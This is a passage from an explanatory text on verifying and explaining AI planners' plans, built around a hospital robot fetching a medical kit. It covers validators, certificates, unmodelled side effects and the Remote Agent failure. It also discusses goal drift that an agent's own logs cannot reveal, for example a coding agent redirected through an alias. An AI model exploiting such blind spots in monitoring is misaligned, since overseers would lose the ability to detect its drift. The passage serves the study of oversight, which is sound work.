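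Pollock also applies the word "sound" to plans, calling a partial-order plan sound if it reaches the goal in every order of steps it allows. The kit plan is unsound without the constraint that puts the return trip after the pick-up, even though an overseer who happened to try the right order would see it succeed.

Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since ten steps in no fixed order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A checker can use the causal links instead. Pollock proves that a plan is sound if each link's supplier produces its fact and comes before the step that needs it, and no step undermines a link. For the kit robot, a checker only has to compare each link with each step. This test is sufficient but not necessary, since a plan with an undermined link may still succeed, for instance if another step happens to restore the lost fact.

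### Checking a plan without trusting the planner

A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't cover bugs in the program that implements it. An overseer can therefore check the plan itself with a plan validator, a separate program that reads the domain model, the starting facts, the goal and the plan. For each step, the validator checks the preconditions and updates the state, and at the end it tests whether the goal holds. It doesn't search, so it can be much simpler than the planner, and it can check a plan from any source. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) names VAL and INVAL as validators that researchers routinely use.

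A validator can have bugs too, so Abdulaziz and Lammich built one in 2018 with a computer-checked proof that it follows the definition of a valid plan. PDDL, the standard language for writing planning problems, has complicated rules once actions take time and overlap, and Abdulaziz and Koller built a validator with the same kind of proof for plans with these actions in 2022.

Helmert and Schindler (2026) point out in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that validating a plan doesn't show that it is optimal, and that when a planner reports that a task is impossible, there is no plan to validate. To support a claim of optimality or impossibility, the planner has to supply a certificate, a proof that a simpler program can check.

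The kit errand is small enough to write such a certificate by hand. Suppose that the ward and the storeroom are the only two places and that each step costs 1. These five statements show that no plan has fewer than four steps:

1. The robot is never in two places at once.
2. If the robot is in the storeroom, it has taken at least one step.
3. If it is holding the kit, it has taken at least two.
4. If it is holding the kit in the ward, it has taken at least three.
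5. If the kit is in the ward, the robot has taken at least four.

All five statements are true at the start, and no action can make any of them false. For example, the robot must be in the storeroom to pick up the kit there. By statement 2, it has then taken at least one step, so after the pick-up it has taken at least two, as statement 3 requires. Statement 1 is necessary because a robot in both rooms at once could take the kit from the shelf and put it down in the ward without a return trip. The result then follows from statement 5. A program can check the certificate by testing the five statements against the starting state, each action and the goal, without searching for a plan.

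The certificates of Dold and colleagues have the same three parts: the statements hold at the start, every action preserves them, and they exclude any goal state below the claimed cost. Dold and colleagues write the statements as inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1, so that an existing proof checker, VeriPB, can verify them. They also show how A*, the usual search algorithm for optimal planning, can write the certificate while it runs. They calculate, by counting operations rather than timing a planner, that this slows the search by at most a constant factor for the two kinds of heuristic they cover. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate, but the certificate has an entry for every state that the search examined, so it can be enormous for a hard problem. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) has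 since given a computer-checked proof that a valid certificate of this kind rules out cheaper plans.

Certificates are harder to produce when actions take time. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate a planning problem into a network of state machines with clocks. An unverified program searches this network and writes a certificate, which a verified program then checks. The system certified 75 of 397 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each. Five unverified tools proved between 2 and 146 of the problems unsolvable, and the certified system did better than two of them. However, 68 of its 75 successes came from a single kind of problem, and most of its failures came from running out of time or memory.

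The software and its proofs come to about 43,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. AI models wrote over 99 per cent of the 15,800 lines that deal with numerical quantities. Isabelle checks every step of a proof, so it matters less who wrote it. People still have to check that the definitions and the theorem mean what they are supposed to mean.

Wang and Abdulaziz also list what a user of their system still has to trust, including Isabelle's core, the compiler, the hardware, the program that reads the PDDL file, and the grounder, which replaces variables in action templates with actual objects. The kit robot's grounder turns "move(from, to)" into "move(ward, storeroom)". If it leaves out an action by mistake, the system may correctly certify that the remaining actions can't reach the goal, and the staff will wrongly conclude that the errand is impossible. Planners need something like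 the grounder that Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, which deals with the corresponding gap in logic solvers. Their grounder writes a proof that its output is equivalent to the user's specification, and checking this proof takes a small constant multiple of the grounding time.

Helmert and Schindler report that certificates are compulsory in some competitions outside planning. The main competition for programs that solve logical formulas has required them since 2013, and the one for checking hardware designs since 2024. They also show that planning certificates are a special case of hardware certificates, so planning researchers may be able to borrow tools. A hospital that only wants to know whether the robot's next plan is valid needs only a validator. Certificates become important when people act on a negative answer, for example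 when they give up on a delivery because the planner has reported that no plan exists.

### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Validators and certificates compare a plan with the domain model, and none of them looks inside the storeroom. Fritz and McIlraith name noisy sensors, unexpected outside events and inaccurate models as reasons why the world may differ from what a planner predicted. The executor and the goal can go wrong too. The kit plan can fail in each of these ways:

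| Assumption | How it can be false | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The model lists every precondition | The storeroom door is locked, and the model doesn't mention doors | The robot gets stuck during step 1 |
| The model describes effects correctly | The kit consists of two boxes, and the gripper lifts only one | The robot delivers half a kit |
| Nothing else changes the facts that the plan needs | A nurse takes the kit while the robot is in the corridor | Step 2 is impossible |
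| The starting facts are true | A scanner misread a label, and the kit was never on the shelf | Step 2 is impossible |
| The executor carries out the steps | The control software freezes after the pick-up | The robot stands in the storeroom holding the kit |
| The goal is what people want | A patient at the far end of the ward needs the kit | The robot leaves it by the entrance, and the plan has succeeded |

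A modeller can fix the first problem by adding "door unlocked" to the preconditions of "move". But the robot also needs a charged battery, a dry floor, a corridor without a bed across it, and no fire alarm that closes the doors. Nobody can list everything that would have to be true for an ordinary action to succeed, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy called the **qualification problem**. Modellers include the conditions that fail often enough, or with serious enough results, to justify the work of adding them. A plan therefore lists only the prerequisites that somebody thought to write down, and an overseer shouldn't assume that nothing else could go wrong.

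The third assumption is built into the guarantee, because line 3 of the proof treats a fact as still true if the latest step didn't delete it. Pollock objects that conventional planning theory takes this for granted. A kit that was on the shelf at noon may be gone at ten past, even if the robot hasn't touched it. Philosophers and AI researchers call the problem of justifying this inference the frame problem. Pollock thinks a planner may reason this way only about certain kinds of facts, and he restricts the goals it may work back from accordingly. In a hospital, for example, it is safer to assume that a wall is still in place than that a medical kit is.

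These failures would look different to someone watching. When the nurse takes the kit, a regressed condition becomes false, and a later section covers how an overseer can detect that. When the software freezes, the condition for the remaining steps ("robot in storeroom; robot holding kit") is still true, and the only sign of trouble is that nothing happens. When the goal is wrong, all the conditions hold and the robot makes good progress.

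### Harm that no condition mentions

The kit plan left out the chair because no step needed a fact about it. Plans leave out harmful side effects for the same reason. Suppose the robot can also reach the storeroom through an isolation room, whose door it pushes open and leaves open. Suppose too that the modeller was careful to give this route the delete effect "isolation door closed".

Before the pick-up, the plan requires "robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free". Regressing this over a trip through the isolation room gives "robot in ward; kit in storeroom; gripper free", exactly as for a trip along the corridor. The formula uses delete effects only to check whether they remove something in the condition, and the condition doesn't include the state of the isolation door. So the planner may return a plan that exposes a patient to infection, even though the model contains the effect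 that causes the exposure. The plan is valid, and optimal if this route is shorter. The causal links don't reveal the problem either, because no step requires the door to be closed.

One remedy is to add "isolation door closed" to the goal. The proviso then rules out opening the door unless a later step closes it. But the goal only has to hold at the end of the plan, so a robot that can close doors might leave this one open until the last step. Helmert and Schindler note that a later version of PDDL has an "always" constraint, which requires a fact to hold throughout the plan. A regression planner could enforce this constraint by adding the protected fact to every regressed condition, which would exclude any step that deletes it.

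*GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2020) uses model checking, an exhaustive search through the states a model can reach, to plan surveys for an underwater vehicle. The same tool can verify that a planning model never produces a plan that leads to a specified undesired event. This is stronger than checking one plan at a time, but somebody must still specify the event beforehand, and the model must include it.

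To look for harms that nobody has named, an overseer could ask for a list of every effect in the plan that no causal link uses. For the corridor route, this list is short and unremarkable, with entries such as the gripper being free at the end. For the other route, it would also show that the isolation door is no longer closed. The list could get long in a detailed model, and it can't show an effect that the modeller left out.

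### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

A famous failure of an autonomous planning system came from the program that carried out the plan. In May 1999, NASA let an AI system, the Remote Agent, control its spacecraft Deep Space 1. Its onboard planner turned general goals, such as firing the ion engine for a set period, into a schedule of activities. A second program, the executive, carried out the schedule, and a third diagnosed faults.

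The planner placed activities on timelines and added whatever each required, rather than using the regression formula. For instance, the spacecraft had to point in the right direction for as long as the engine was firing. These requirements served the same purpose as preconditions. The plan left many start and end times flexible within limits, much as a partial-order plan leaves some orderings open.

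The experiment began on 17 May. The next morning, engineers noticed that the engine was still on after it should have stopped. The Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The engineers ended the run, studied the data and found the cause the same day. Two threads of the executive, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal from the other. A few lines of code lacked protection against one thread interfering at the wrong moment. The timing that caused this had never occurred in ground tests.

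The plan correctly included switching the engine off, and a validator would have had no reason to reject it. The executive failed to take that step, and the guarantee assumes that every step is carried out. On 21 May the team ran a shorter scenario that met the remaining aims of the experiment.

Researchers could have found the fault before the flight by examining the executive's code, but not by examining plans. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000), by Klaus Havelund and colleagues, reports that before the mission a group applied a model checker to another part of the executive and found five errors in how its threads interacted. One had the same structure as the error that later stopped the experiment. After the failure, a separate verification team examined the code and soon found the error responsible. This work suggests that an organisation that verifies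 its planner should put at least as much effort into verifying the program that executes the plans.

### Can a system's own record show that its goal is still the right one?

The engineers could tell something was wrong because they knew when the engine was supposed to stop. The overseer of a robot with the wrong goal has no such clue. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that in some cases no inspection of the system's internal record can reveal the mistake. By "record" they mean everything the system can read: its inputs, states, outputs and logs. "Drift" means that the goal in the record, given what its words refer to in the world, differs from the goal an authorised person set.

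The proof assumes that two runs can produce identical records even though the system has drifted in only one of them, and that the record is the monitor's only input. The monitor gives the same answer for the same input, so it must be wrong about one of the runs. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that must update service A and reaches it through an alias. If somebody redirects the alias to service B and every response looks the same, the agent's record will be identical whichever service it updated. The kit robot has a similar weakness. Its goal is `at(kit, ward)`, and it finds the kit by a shelf label. If someone has swapped the labels, the robot may bring a training kit full of empty packets, and its log will match that of a correct delivery.

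The proof is valid and very short, but its conclusion depends on whether there are two possible runs that leave the same record even though the system has drifted in only one of them. Li and colleagues accept this and say that such a pair has to be established for each deployment. Sometimes the pair is easy to eliminate. For example, if the robot scans a tamper-proof code on the kit itself, the two runs no longer leave the same record. In general, extra information is enough to determine whether the system has drifted exactly when any two possible runs that match in both the record and the extra information also match in whether the system has drifted.

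A digital signature can establish a good deal about where a goal came from, but not whether the goal is still in force. Suppose the head nurse signs each goal and the robot stores the signature. The record can then show that the nurse approved those words, provided nobody has stolen the key. It can't show whether the nurse has since cancelled the order, for example in a phone call that never reached the robot.

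The argument also applies to starting facts, not only to goals. By the same reasoning, a record can't certify that the storeroom door is unlocked if the robot's sensors would report the same thing either way. Swapped labels could themselves count as a false starting fact, and the remedy would still be to check the label.

Li and colleagues conclude that systems which serve people can't do without human judgment. Their proof shows only that some information must come from outside the record, and a barcode scanner can sometimes supply that. Their case for human judgment rests on a separate premise, that only a person or an institution may set or revise the goal. That premise is reasonable for a hospital, but it is a view about who should be in charge, which a mathematical proof can't establish.

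No program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. Such a program could also determine whether any given computation will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. This doesn't affect the guarantee for the kit plan, because the plan has four steps and anyone can check a fixed number of steps by simulating them.

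## How does the record of a plan answer "why this step?"

The causal links in the plan record can explain to a nurse why the robot goes to the storeroom. A validator can confirm that the kit plan works without giving that reason. Pollock calls the links' function "essentially explanatory", since they record why the planner built the plan as it did. An agent can also use them to repair a plan, because they show what a failed step was for.

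### Following the links to the goal

To explain a step, a program follows its links forward until they reach the goal. For the outward trip, this gives:

1. Going to the storeroom puts the robot in the storeroom, where it must be to pick up the kit.
2. Picking up the kit puts it in the gripper, where it must be before the robot can put it down.
3. Putting the kit down in the ward achieves the goal.

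The answer to the nurse is then: "The robot is going to the storeroom to pick up the kit, so that it can put the kit down in the ward."

But the outward trip also has a link to the return trip, which starts in the storeroom. Following that link gives the explanation "The robot is going to the storeroom so that it can drive from the storeroom to the ward, so that it can put the kit down there." Every link in this chain is real, but nobody would accept it as a reason for leaving the ward. A program that explains plans therefore has to choose between chains as well as find them.

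### Turning the chain into a proof

*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) gives the most formal version of this idea. It uses hybrid planning, which combines causal links with a hierarchy of tasks. An abstract task, such as "send the picture", can't be done in a single step. The planner breaks it down with a *method*, a predefined set of smaller tasks, and continues until only executable steps remain.

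Their system describes a finished plan with two kinds of facts:

- cr(*s*, *f*, *t*) means that step *s* supplies fact *f* to step *t*. This is a causal link.
- dr(*s*, *m*, *t*) means that the planner introduced *s* when it used method *m* to break down task *t*.

Four rules then determine which steps are "necessary". A step *s* is necessary if at least one of these holds:

- *s* supplies a fact that is part of the goal;
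- *s* supplies a fact to a step *t*, and *t* is necessary;
- *s* belongs to the initial plan, the list of tasks that the planner received as part of the problem;
- *s* comes from breaking down a task *t*, and *t* is necessary.

The example that Seegebarth and colleagues use is a plan for sending a picture from a smartphone. It begins by opening the photo album, and the user wants to know why. The chain of reasons is:

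1. Opening the album puts the phone into album mode, which the user needs in order to select a picture.
2. Selecting a picture is a precondition for pressing "send by e-mail".
3. Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of the method for the abstract task "send the picture".
4. "Send the picture" is in the initial plan.

The proof starts at the bottom of this list and moves up. "Send the picture" is necessary because it was part of the problem, so pressing "send by e-mail" is necessary, and so are selecting a picture and opening the album. Seegebarth and colleagues call the proof a *raw explanation*, which another program can turn into text, speech or a diagram.

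Finding a proof is easy because the planner only adds a step to supply a fact or to break down a task, so any chain of links leads to the goal or the initial plan. The harder problem is the number of chains. Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on one plan with 26 executable steps, which the planner had reached by breaking down 21 abstract ones. For each of these 47 steps, the program had two seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find as many explanations as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961, and finished the search in time for 37 of the steps. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal, so early steps tend to have the most.

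An overseer wants one explanation, not 961. Seegebarth and colleagues suggest choosing by length, how important the steps are, and whether the user already knows the tasks, but they didn't test any of these criteria. Their experiment shows that a computer can produce candidate explanations fast enough for a conversation, at least for a plan of this size.

The same system can explain the order of two steps. It cites a causal link if one step supplies a fact to the other, or a threat if the planner imposed the order to remove that threat, as with the kit robot's pick-up and return trip. Sometimes the plan leaves the order open and the program that presents it picks one. In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues suggest that the system should then tell the user this and offer to change the order.

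### From proof to sentences

Bercher and colleagues turn the proofs into English with templates. A causal link becomes "This provides that…, needed to…", and a decomposition becomes "Do this to…". Their system helps people set up a home cinema. If a user asks why they should plug a particular cable into the receiver, it answers that this connects the Blu-ray player to the receiver, which gives the receiver an audio signal. That signal is needed to connect the receiver to the television, which gives the television the audio signal the goal requires. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* is based on the same method and answers questions in English or German about plans from the university's PANDA planner.

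A chain of dozens of links is tiring to read, even in good English. Seegebarth and colleagues shorten such chains by moving up the task hierarchy. An abstract task inherits the links of the steps inside it, except for links that begin and end within the task. In the phone example, "display the picture" contains opening the album and selecting a picture, so it supplies the selected picture that "send the picture" needs. The explanation can then refer to these two tasks and leave out the button presses.

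Facts can be abstract too. Without abstract facts, the system could say that the user should send the picture because the goal is to have it attached to an e-mail. This is true, but it confuses the means with the end, since people attach pictures in order to send them. The modeller can therefore define "picture transferred" to mean that the picture is attached and the e-mail sent, printed and the fax sent, or attached and the multimedia message sent. The system can then say that the user should send the picture because they want somebody to have it.

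For the kit robot, a modeller could define "fetch the kit" as going to the storeroom and picking it up, and "deliver the kit" as driving back and putting it down. The answer to "why go to the storeroom?" would then be that the robot has to fetch the kit before delivering it, and going to the storeroom is part of fetching it. But the modeller has to write this hierarchy, and the explanations will only be as natural as the tasks it defines.

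Canal, Krivić and colleagues, in *PlanVerb*, describe a program that needs no hierarchy. A modeller instead tags each action with a verb, a subject and prepositional phrases. For "move", the tags might be "go" or "travel", the robot, "from the ward" and "to the storeroom". PlanVerb then works on the finished plan:

1. It starts from the actions that achieve goals and traces the causal links backward.
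2. It sorts the reasons for each action into immediate and deferred ones. A later action is an immediate reason if every action from the one in question up to it supplies something to it. Otherwise the reason is deferred, and the text uses a word like "later".
3. It filters the actions and reasons according to the user's settings.
4. It conjugates the verbs and joins the clauses with phrases such as "so" or "which will allow me to".

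In the kit plan, picking up the kit is an immediate reason for going to the storeroom because it directly follows that step. The return trip is only a deferred reason because the pick-up comes in between and supplies nothing to it. A user who turns off some deferred reasons may therefore never see the odd explanation that the robot goes to the storeroom in order to leave it.

The settings control how much detail the text contains, which actions or objects it covers, whether it summarises, and how many reasons it gives. Canal and colleagues' PlanVerb summarises a plan by merging similar actions. If a robot drives from a shelf to a coffee table and then to a counter, the text describes one trip from the shelf to the counter "via coffee table". The most abstract setting omits the coffee table. Users can also ask about a single action, and PlanVerb prompts them to clarify if the question is ambiguous,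 for example because the robot goes to the kitchen twice.

### When "in order to" is the wrong phrase

A causal link records that one step supplies a condition another step needs, but not that anyone wanted it to. Lindner and Olz give an example in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*. A robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure that there is coke in the fridge at the end. The fridge holds only one coke, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the coke empties the fridge, which creates a causal link from serving to refilling. Translating this link in the usual way gives the misleading explanation that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge.

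The problem is that the empty fridge makes the refill *necessary* as well as possible. Lindner and Olz propose detecting such cases by supposing that a fact that holds just before a step is false, then checking whether the plan could still reach the goal without that step, leaving out later steps as well if that helps. If it could, the fact made the step necessary. If the fridge were still full after the robot had served the coke, it would not need refilling. A better explanation is therefore that serving the coke empties the fridge, which *requires* refilling it.

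This test also helps with the kit. Just before the return trip, the robot is outside the ward. If it were inside, it could put the kit down at once, so the return trip is necessary because the robot is outside. The explanation becomes "Going to the storeroom takes the robot out of the ward, so it has to come back", which is much better than saying that the robot goes there in order to come back.

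Lindner and Olz also find reasons that causal links don't capture. If a robot passes too close to somebody and then apologises, there may be no causal link between the two actions, because a robot can apologise at any time. Their test detects the connection, since the apology would have been unnecessary if the robot had kept its distance. However, the test is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing a three-step plan and wording the explanation took 120 milliseconds, but the time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

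They also warn against shortening a chain by leaving out its middle steps. Serving coke leads to refilling the fridge, and refilling leads to coke in the fridge, but it would be absurd to say that serving coke achieves coke in the fridge. Seegebarth and colleagues consider skipping steps that the user can fill in, but accept that doing so would make the explanation formally incorrect.

### What the proof proves

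These explanations are guaranteed to be correct only about the planner's model, although Seegebarth and colleagues write that users can always feel certain about them because they are correct if the planner is sound. If the kit is no longer on the shelf, the explanation is still that the robot is going to the storeroom "to pick up the kit", and the proof is still valid. The chain also leaves out side effects that no later step needs, such as a door that the robot leaves open.

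The explanation also doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan. Planners that search forward usually don't store causal links, but a program can rebuild them for any valid plan. It links each precondition to the nearest earlier step that supplies the fact, or to the starting state if no step does. Suppose a planner strung actions together at random until a validator accepted the result. If it eventually produced the four-step kit plan, the nurse would get the same reason for the trip to the storeroom as from a planner that had regressed the goal.

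A causal chain justifies a plan but doesn't report how the planner chose it. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) similarly distinguishes causal rationale, which covers why a step is in the plan, from decision rationale, which covers the options the planner considered and its criteria for choosing. Pollock's remark about why the planner built the plan as it did holds for a planner that creates the causal links as it works, but links that somebody reconstructs later don't record what the planner did. Explanations from a hierarchy are partly historical because the dr facts come from the planning process. These facts record which method the planner used, but not which ones it rejected.

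The word "necessary" is also too strong. Seegebarth and colleagues use it to mean that removing the step would spoil this plan, not that every possible plan must contain the step. Even this is slightly too strong, because a redundant action can have a causal link, as Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati point out in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) gives an example in which somebody who wants a cup of hot water pours it from a hot kettle and then puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last action that makes the water hot, so it gets the link to the goal, although the water was already hot. Bercher and colleagues later described these proofs more modestly, as giving the purpose of a step within the plan.

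Fink and Yang define stricter tests. A plan is *well-justified* if removing any single step would break it, and *perfectly justified* if removing any group of steps would. The six-step plan in which the robot first lifts the chair and puts it down again passes only the first test. The robot can't put down a chair it hasn't lifted, and its gripper isn't free for the kit while it holds the chair, so neither step can be removed alone. But the plan still works without both steps, so they are unnecessary.

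This is easy to check for six steps, which have only 64 subsets, but Fink and Yang report that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every plan. They offer a faster method that removes one step, then every step that this makes impossible, and checks whether the goal still holds at the end. It would show that the plan doesn't need the chair. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp report that plans often contain removable actions when the planner doesn't look for the best solution.

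### A detour through the lobby

A plan can pass all of these tests and still be needlessly long. Suppose that the hospital also has a lobby, and that the robot can drive directly between any two of the three places. The planner returns five steps:

1. move(ward, lobby)
2. move(lobby, storeroom)
3. pickUp(kit, storeroom)
4. move(storeroom, ward)
5. putDown(kit, ward)

The robot is going to the storeroom by way of the lobby, although it could drive straight there. If the nurse asks why it is going to the lobby, the plan's causal links still contain a true reason for each leg: the robot has to be in the lobby to drive from the lobby to the storeroom, and it has to be in the storeroom to pick up the kit.

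Deleting steps from the longer plan doesn't reveal the detour, because the shorter plan uses a step, move(ward, storeroom), that the longer one lacks. Without the first leg of the detour the second is impossible, and without both the robot never gets to the storeroom.

| Test | Chair-lifting plan | Lobby plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every step supplies something that a later step or the goal needs | Passes | Passes |
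| No single step is removable | Passes | Passes |
| No group of steps is removable | Fails | Passes |
| No shorter plan exists | Fails | Fails |

A summary could even hide the detour. PlanVerb merges journeys, so it would describe the robot as going from the ward to the storeroom "via the lobby" or, at the most abstract setting, simply from the ward to the storeroom. Omitting the lobby would be a sensible way to save words if it didn't matter, but here it is the one detail that might have made the nurse suspicious.

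The detour might also be a good idea. Perhaps the direct corridor is full of beds, and the planner penalized that route accordingly. The causal chain is the same whether the detour is clever or silly, so an overseer can't tell which it is unless someone compares the plan with the direct route.

### What a search trace would add

A search trace could show how the detour came about. The planner may have evaluated the direct route and rejected it as requiring too many resources. It may have found the lobby route first and stopped searching. Or a modeller may have forgotten to list the direct route. An overseer would accept the plan in the first case, ask for a better one in the second, and correct the model in the third.

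But a trace of the search is usually far too long to read. The record of a six-step plan has six entries. If the planner has ten possible actions at every point, though, there are a million six-step sequences, and a poorly guided search may try a large share of them.

Many of the decisions in a trace are also uninteresting. Polyak and Tate sketch what a decision record might contain for one cycle of a simple planner's work on the three-block tower problem. The planner has six open issues and takes the first, because it always deals with them in order. It then decides to add a step that clears block A, and again takes the first option on its list when choosing where to put the block that is sitting on A. The record accurately describes how the planner made these choices, but gives no reason to think they were good.

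Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, try to make such records usable for robots that choose among plans written in advance by a programmer. Their system logs only certain events, such as the robot selecting a plan, taking an action or changing its beliefs. To answer a question, it works back through the log, leaves out events unlikely to interest an end user, and replaces logical terms with ordinary phrases from a dictionary. The answer comes from what the program actually did, unlike a rebuilt causal chain. However, when several plans apply, the robot by default picks the one that comes first in the program, so the true answer to "why this plan?" may be that the programmer happened to write it first.

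Even a complete trace might not settle whether the robot should go through the lobby. If the planner stopped as soon as it found the lobby route, the trace contains no estimate of how long the direct route would have taken, and somebody would have to work that out separately.

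## How can a planner answer "why not something else?"

An overseer who asks why the robot goes through the lobby rather than straight to the storeroom is asking a **contrastive question**, one of the form "why this rather than that?" People often leave the "that" unspoken, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed anything at all.

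### What people ask about plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. Each person watched three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They replayed each animation until they had no new questions. Of the 168 questions they wrote down, 157 were "why" questions. Krarup and colleagues sorted 151 of these into seven types, each of which implies a constraint on an alternative plan:

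| Question | Number | Constraint on the alternative plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Leave the action out |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 | Swap the actions and replan from there |
| Why isn't this action in the plan? | 17 | Include the action |
| Why does this action come before that one? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period? | 6 | Allow the action only within the period |
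| Why does this action happen now, and not earlier or later? | 6 | Move the action by at least a given time |
| Why doesn't this action happen within a certain period? | 2 | Include the action within the period |

The other 17 questions began with "what" or "how", or had nothing to do with the plan.

The instructions may have favoured "why" questions a little, because for two of the animations people could ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, which had no such restriction, were also "why" questions. The classification is more debatable. Krarup and colleagues read the 75 questions in the top row as "why do this rather than not do it?", but some of the people who asked them may only have wanted to know what the action was for, which a causal chain would explain.

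The participants also knew the scenarios well, because the researchers had described them in detail. Krarup and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people assessed a program playing the computer game StarCraft. Over 70 per cent of the questions in that study were "what" questions, mostly about things the viewers couldn't see. An overseer who can't see into the storeroom may also want to know what is happening before asking why.

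### From a question to a second plan

To answer a contrastive question, Krarup and colleagues have the planner make a second plan that does what the person suggests. The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the question into a constraint that the current plan breaks.
2. Add the constraint to the planning problem, so that every plan for the new problem is also a valid plan for the old one.
3. Run the same planner on the new problem.
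4. Check the result against the original model with a validator.
5. Show both plans side by side with their costs, and use colours to mark the actions that are new, missing or at a different time.
6. Let the person ask another question about either plan, or stop.

Step 2 needs no special planner. To forbid an action, the program creates a fact meaning "this action hasn't happened", makes it true at the start, adds it to the goal, and has the action delete it. To require an action, the program creates a fact meaning "this action has happened", which only that action can add, and adds it to the goal. A goal-regression planner can handle both changes. It will never regress over the forbidden action, because that action deletes part of the goal and no action can restore it.

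Suppose that two corridors connect the ward and the storeroom. Driving along the north corridor takes the robot 4 minutes. The south corridor takes only 3, but it has a fire door that closes behind the robot and takes 2 minutes to open. Picking the kit up and putting it down take a minute each. The robot plans to use the north corridor both ways, and the nurse asks, "Why not use the other corridor?" This could mean using the south corridor for at least one of the trips, or avoiding the north corridor altogether:

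| Constraint | Way out | Way back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | north, 4 min | north, 4 min | 10 min |
| Use the south corridor at least once | south, 5 min | north, 4 min | 11 min |
| Don't use the north corridor | south, 5 min | south, 5 min | 12 min |

The nurse can now see that the south corridor would take two minutes longer because of the wait for the fire door. If the nurse knows that somebody has wedged the door open, the comparison also reveals a mistake in the domain model. The causal links of the original plan couldn't have revealed it, because that plan doesn't involve the door.

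The reason for a difference isn't always easy to see. In a warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues, a robot named Tom prepares a shelf and then drives away from it. The last trip looks pointless, but forbidding it lengthens the plan from 20 to 23.5 minutes. If Tom stays, it blocks the shelf and a second robot can't deliver a pallet there. The coloured display shows the delay, but users have to work out the blocking for themselves. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their display doesn't use the causal links, and people who tried the system also wanted reasons.

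A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a useless way. When the question was why Tom doesn't prepare a different shelf, the planner produced a plan in which Tom prepares it and nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter encoding that requires a causal chain from the suggested action to the goal. The planner produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet on the shelf, picks it up again and carries on. A user might conclude from either plan that preparing the shelf is a bad idea, when the planner may just have failed to find a good use for it.

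### How long the answer takes

A planner has to answer these questions quickly to be useful to an overseer. Krarup and colleagues measured how much planning time a question's constraint adds, using 12 problems from planning competitions. They generated ten random questions of each of the seven types for each problem, 840 in all, and usually gave the planner three minutes per question. For every problem, the median increase in the time to a first plan was under 4 seconds. The largest increase and the largest decrease both came from one hard problem, which took 245 seconds without any constraint. One question added 117 seconds, and another removed nearly all of the 245. A constraint can make planning faster because it rules out dead ends that the planner would otherwise explore.

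They also asked up to 12 random questions in a row about each of 30 problems, keeping the constraints from earlier questions. With five minutes per question, the planner still found a plan after all 12 questions for 20 of the problems.

On the harder problems, the constrained plan was often better than the original. In one case, the constraint from a question shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85. The constrained plan was also valid for the original problem, so the planner had failed to find it. This is a good reason to ask "why not?" even about a plan that looks fine. It is also a reason not to give up on a suggestion too soon, because the planner can also fail to find a better plan that includes the suggestion.

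### What "no plan found" means

The planner found no plan in time for 86 of the 840 questions, but it did not prove that a plan was impossible in any of these cases. They included all 20 questions about leaving out an action in the two smallest problems about astronauts' schedules. Krarup and colleagues suggest that some of those actions may have been indispensable, but the planner couldn't confirm this.

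"No plan found" can therefore mean that no plan exists or that the planner ran out of time. The nurse should drop the suggestion if no plan exists, but could perhaps allow another minute if the planner ran out of time. If a problem has a finite number of states, a planner with enough time and memory can determine whether a plan exists by searching them all. But if the model contains unrestricted numerical quantities, no program can determine this in every case.

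Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, addresses this ambiguity in systems that combine discrete steps with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge. When a planner fails, Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines everything the system could do within a limited number of steps. If the goal can't be reached, no plan exists within that limit, although a longer one might.

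### Wishes that exclude each other

A second plan is only one example of what would happen if the planner followed the overseer's suggestion. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) gives answers that cover all plans. The method starts from a list of plan properties that somebody might want and finds the conflicts among them, which are sets of properties that no plan can have together. A conflict is minimal if, when any one property is dropped, some plan can have all the rest.

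Suppose that the nurse would like three things:

- the kit arrives within 11 minutes;
- the robot avoids the north corridor on the way out;
- the robot avoids the north corridor on the way back.

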